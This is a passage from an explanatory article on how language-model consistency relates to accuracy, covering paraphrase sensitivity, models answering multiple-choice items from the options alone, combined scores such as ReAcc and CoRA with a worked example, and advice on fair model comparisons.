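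Arithmetic probably explains part of this difference. A model that is 90 per cent accurate on each of two wordings of the same questions must give the same answer to at least 80 per cent of them. At 30 per cent accuracy there is no such minimum, yet a model that always chooses the same option is perfectly consistent across wordings. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), for example, Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on clinical questions and also the least accurate, with 33 to 43.5 per cent correct.

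An accuracy score can also stay almost constant while many individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions and found that accuracy usually changed little. But on some benchmarks, a model answered more than 23 per cent of questions correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another.

Within one model, a stable answer is more likely to be right, but how much more depends on the subject. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as one about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and measured how much the model's answers shifted. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one was more stable 92 per cent of the time on school arithmetic but 60 per cent on high-school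 statistics. Chance would give 50 per cent. Repeating the unchanged question gave 86 and 58 per cent, so the subject mattered much more than the added sentence.

Forecasting studies also link consistency to accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), violations of some rules correlated strongly with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which training a model on event outcomes reduced its violations, although the training did not target them. However, ordinary fine-tuning made the d3 models more accurate but less coherent, so improving accuracy does not reliably improve coherence.

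The same is true of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Matta and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer the same probability, equal to its overall accuracy. In their tests, a Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325 after further training on human preferences, but its violations of the product rule grew by 15 per cent. They claim more broadly in their abstract that common improvements to calibration leave structural violations unchanged, but one of their own results contradicts this. Asking a smaller Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error and also reduced its product-rule violations from 0.244 to 0.144.

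### Correct answers without the question

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, because models can often find the correct option without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models on three benchmarks, giving them only the answer options. All twelve beat chance, and GPT-5 answered 55.7 per cent of items correctly on ARC, a school science test on which guessing would score about 25 per cent.

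One item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

Other successes required more skill, since the models often tried to work out the missing question and then answer it. On ARC, the question they guessed matched the original 83 per cent of the time when they chose the correct option and 9 per cent when they did not. Balepur and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the items in training, but no guessed question was identical to the original.

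*BenchMarker* (2026) found that models are much more accurate on items they can also answer from the options alone. The options in those items may give away the answer, or the items may simply be easy.

Cocchieri and colleagues argue that their reliability scores expose this kind of guessing. Without the questions, three models typically chose correctly on 40 to 50 per cent of the medical items, but their ReAcc was below 10 per cent. Most of that difference may come from the "none of the provided options" form, on which accuracy was only 1 to 19 per cent. A model that cannot see the question has little way of knowing that the correct option is missing. Reordering the options would be a much weaker test, because a model that picks the car engine as the only item not found in a kitchen could do so wherever it appears in the list, and would be both accurate and consistent.

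### Scores that combine accuracy and consistency

The simplest combined score gives credit for a question only when the model answers every variant correctly. Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this consistent accuracy. Platypus2-13B was the most accurate of the 13-billion-parameter models they tested, scoring 57.1 per cent on the original questions. It scored 37.6 per cent and dropped to third place when it also had to answer correctly with shuffled options and with emoji labels. ReAcc is the same kind of score, using seven forms of each question.

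Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, proposed a score called CoRA, for consistency-rebalanced accuracy. If a is the accuracy on the original questions and r is the share of questions answered correctly in every variant, then

CoRA = a × (1 − (a − r))

The next table applies these scores to two invented models that answer 100 questions in four forms each. Each model answers 80 questions correctly in each form, but not always the same 80.

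| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in all four forms | 77 | 50 |
| Questions right in three forms | 4 | 40 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer in all four | 19 | 10 |
| Accuracy on each form | 80% | 80% |
| Consistent accuracy, or ReAcc | 77% | 50% |
| ReCon | 96% | 60% |
| CoRA | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over the forms | 81% | 90% |

CoRA for Model X is 0.80 × (1 − 0.03), and for Model Y it is 0.80 × (1 − 0.30). Model X does better on all three reliability scores. But each model gave 80 wrong answers out of 400, and Model X's are harder to detect because it repeats 76 of them in all four forms of a question. Half of Model Y's wrong answers are isolated, so a majority vote removes them. If a developer can ask each question only once, the models are equally accurate. If a developer can make four requests per question, Model Y is the better choice,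 even though it is less consistent.

The two models have the same accuracy on every form, which is rare in real comparisons. In Cavalin and colleagues' study, the medical models MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 scored 0.74 and 0.73 on the original questions and 0.32 and 0.42 on CoRA. Their average accuracy over all variants was 0.69 and 0.75, so part of the gap in CoRA is a difference in accuracy.

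CoRA also favours weak models, because it subtracts r from a instead of dividing. BioMistral scored 0.38 on the original questions and 0.11 on all variants together, so it answered every variant correctly for fewer than a third of those it got right. BioMedical Llama3 scored 0.73 and 0.31, so its share was 42 per cent. Yet CoRA's consistency factor is 0.73 for BioMistral and only 0.58 for BioMedical Llama3. CoRA can even fall as accuracy on the original questions rises. If r stays at 0.10 while a rises from 0.55 to 0.90, CoRA falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

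Every such score also depends on the number and choice of variants. One of Zhou and colleagues' variants shows the model only the correct option and asks whether it is correct, so a model that always answers "correct" gets full marks. Baichuan2-7B scored 88.5 per cent on that variant and 54.3 per cent on the original questions. Separate results for each variant make this problem obvious, whereas a single combined score would hide it.

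### What a fair comparison should report

A comparison of two models' consistency should begin with their accuracy on every variant of the questions, not just the originals. If one model is less accurate on double negatives, that alone may explain its extra contradictions.

The report should then give the number of violations alongside the number expected from those accuracies. When the formula for pairs does not apply, simulation is a simple way to estimate the expected number. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, creates 100 simulated responders for each model that match its accuracy but make errors at random. A tester could do the same for linked question sets, and could place more of the errors on hard items.

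Publishing only a chance-corrected coefficient is not enough, because different corrections can give conflicting results. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* reports that after a change in the rule for which text to count, Cohen's kappa rose for all six pairs of systems, while another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, fell for all six. The two coefficients make different assumptions about how much agreement would occur by chance.

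The tester should also read the answers from both models in the same way and repeat identical requests. Cocchieri and colleagues asked each question only once in each form, so for models whose answers were sampled, ReCon mixes random variation with sensitivity to the question's form.

Testing people on the same questions helps show whether a fault lies in the model or in the test. LogiHard's volunteers scored only 4.5 points lower on the transformed questions, which suggests that people found the new form manageable. In *HumanVQA*, people who viewed the images at their own pace agreed with the other participants at a kappa of 0.51 to 0.63, while the best models reached about 0.4 with the human consensus, so disagreement among people does not explain the models' lower figure. However, a human baseline is not a standard of correctness, since the people whose probabilities Imannezhad and colleagues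 compared with GPT-5's were far less coherent than the model.

### Whether passing would show reasoning

A program could pass every consistency check without reasoning about the subject. It could choose an option at random, store the choice, and use fixed rules to work out the answers to the related questions. On four-option questions, it would be perfectly consistent and, on average, 25 per cent accurate. If it took the correct option from an answer key instead, it would also be perfectly accurate, so even perfect scores on both measures do not prove that a model did the reasoning the original question was meant to test.

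Passing would still be evidence that a language model has the narrower ability to apply "or" and "not" correctly. The model can answer the original question without reasoning if it can recall where Madagascar is, but the rest of the set also requires this ability. The evidence is weaker when the model has trained on the same kinds of variant, as the d3 models did under CORE.

A model that fails a consistency test may still be able to reason, since it may have misread the wording or not used an ability it has. Richardson and colleagues found that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones, but they warn against concluding that the larger models are worse reasoners overall.

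Invented facts would make a better test of reasoning than real ones. A prompt could describe an imaginary island in the Pacific and ask the five kinds of question from the Madagascar example, then move the island to the Atlantic and ask again. A model cannot have memorized the answers, and it cannot make them consistent by repeating a mistake about geography. To pass, it has to answer correctly both times, changing only the answers that depend on the ocean.
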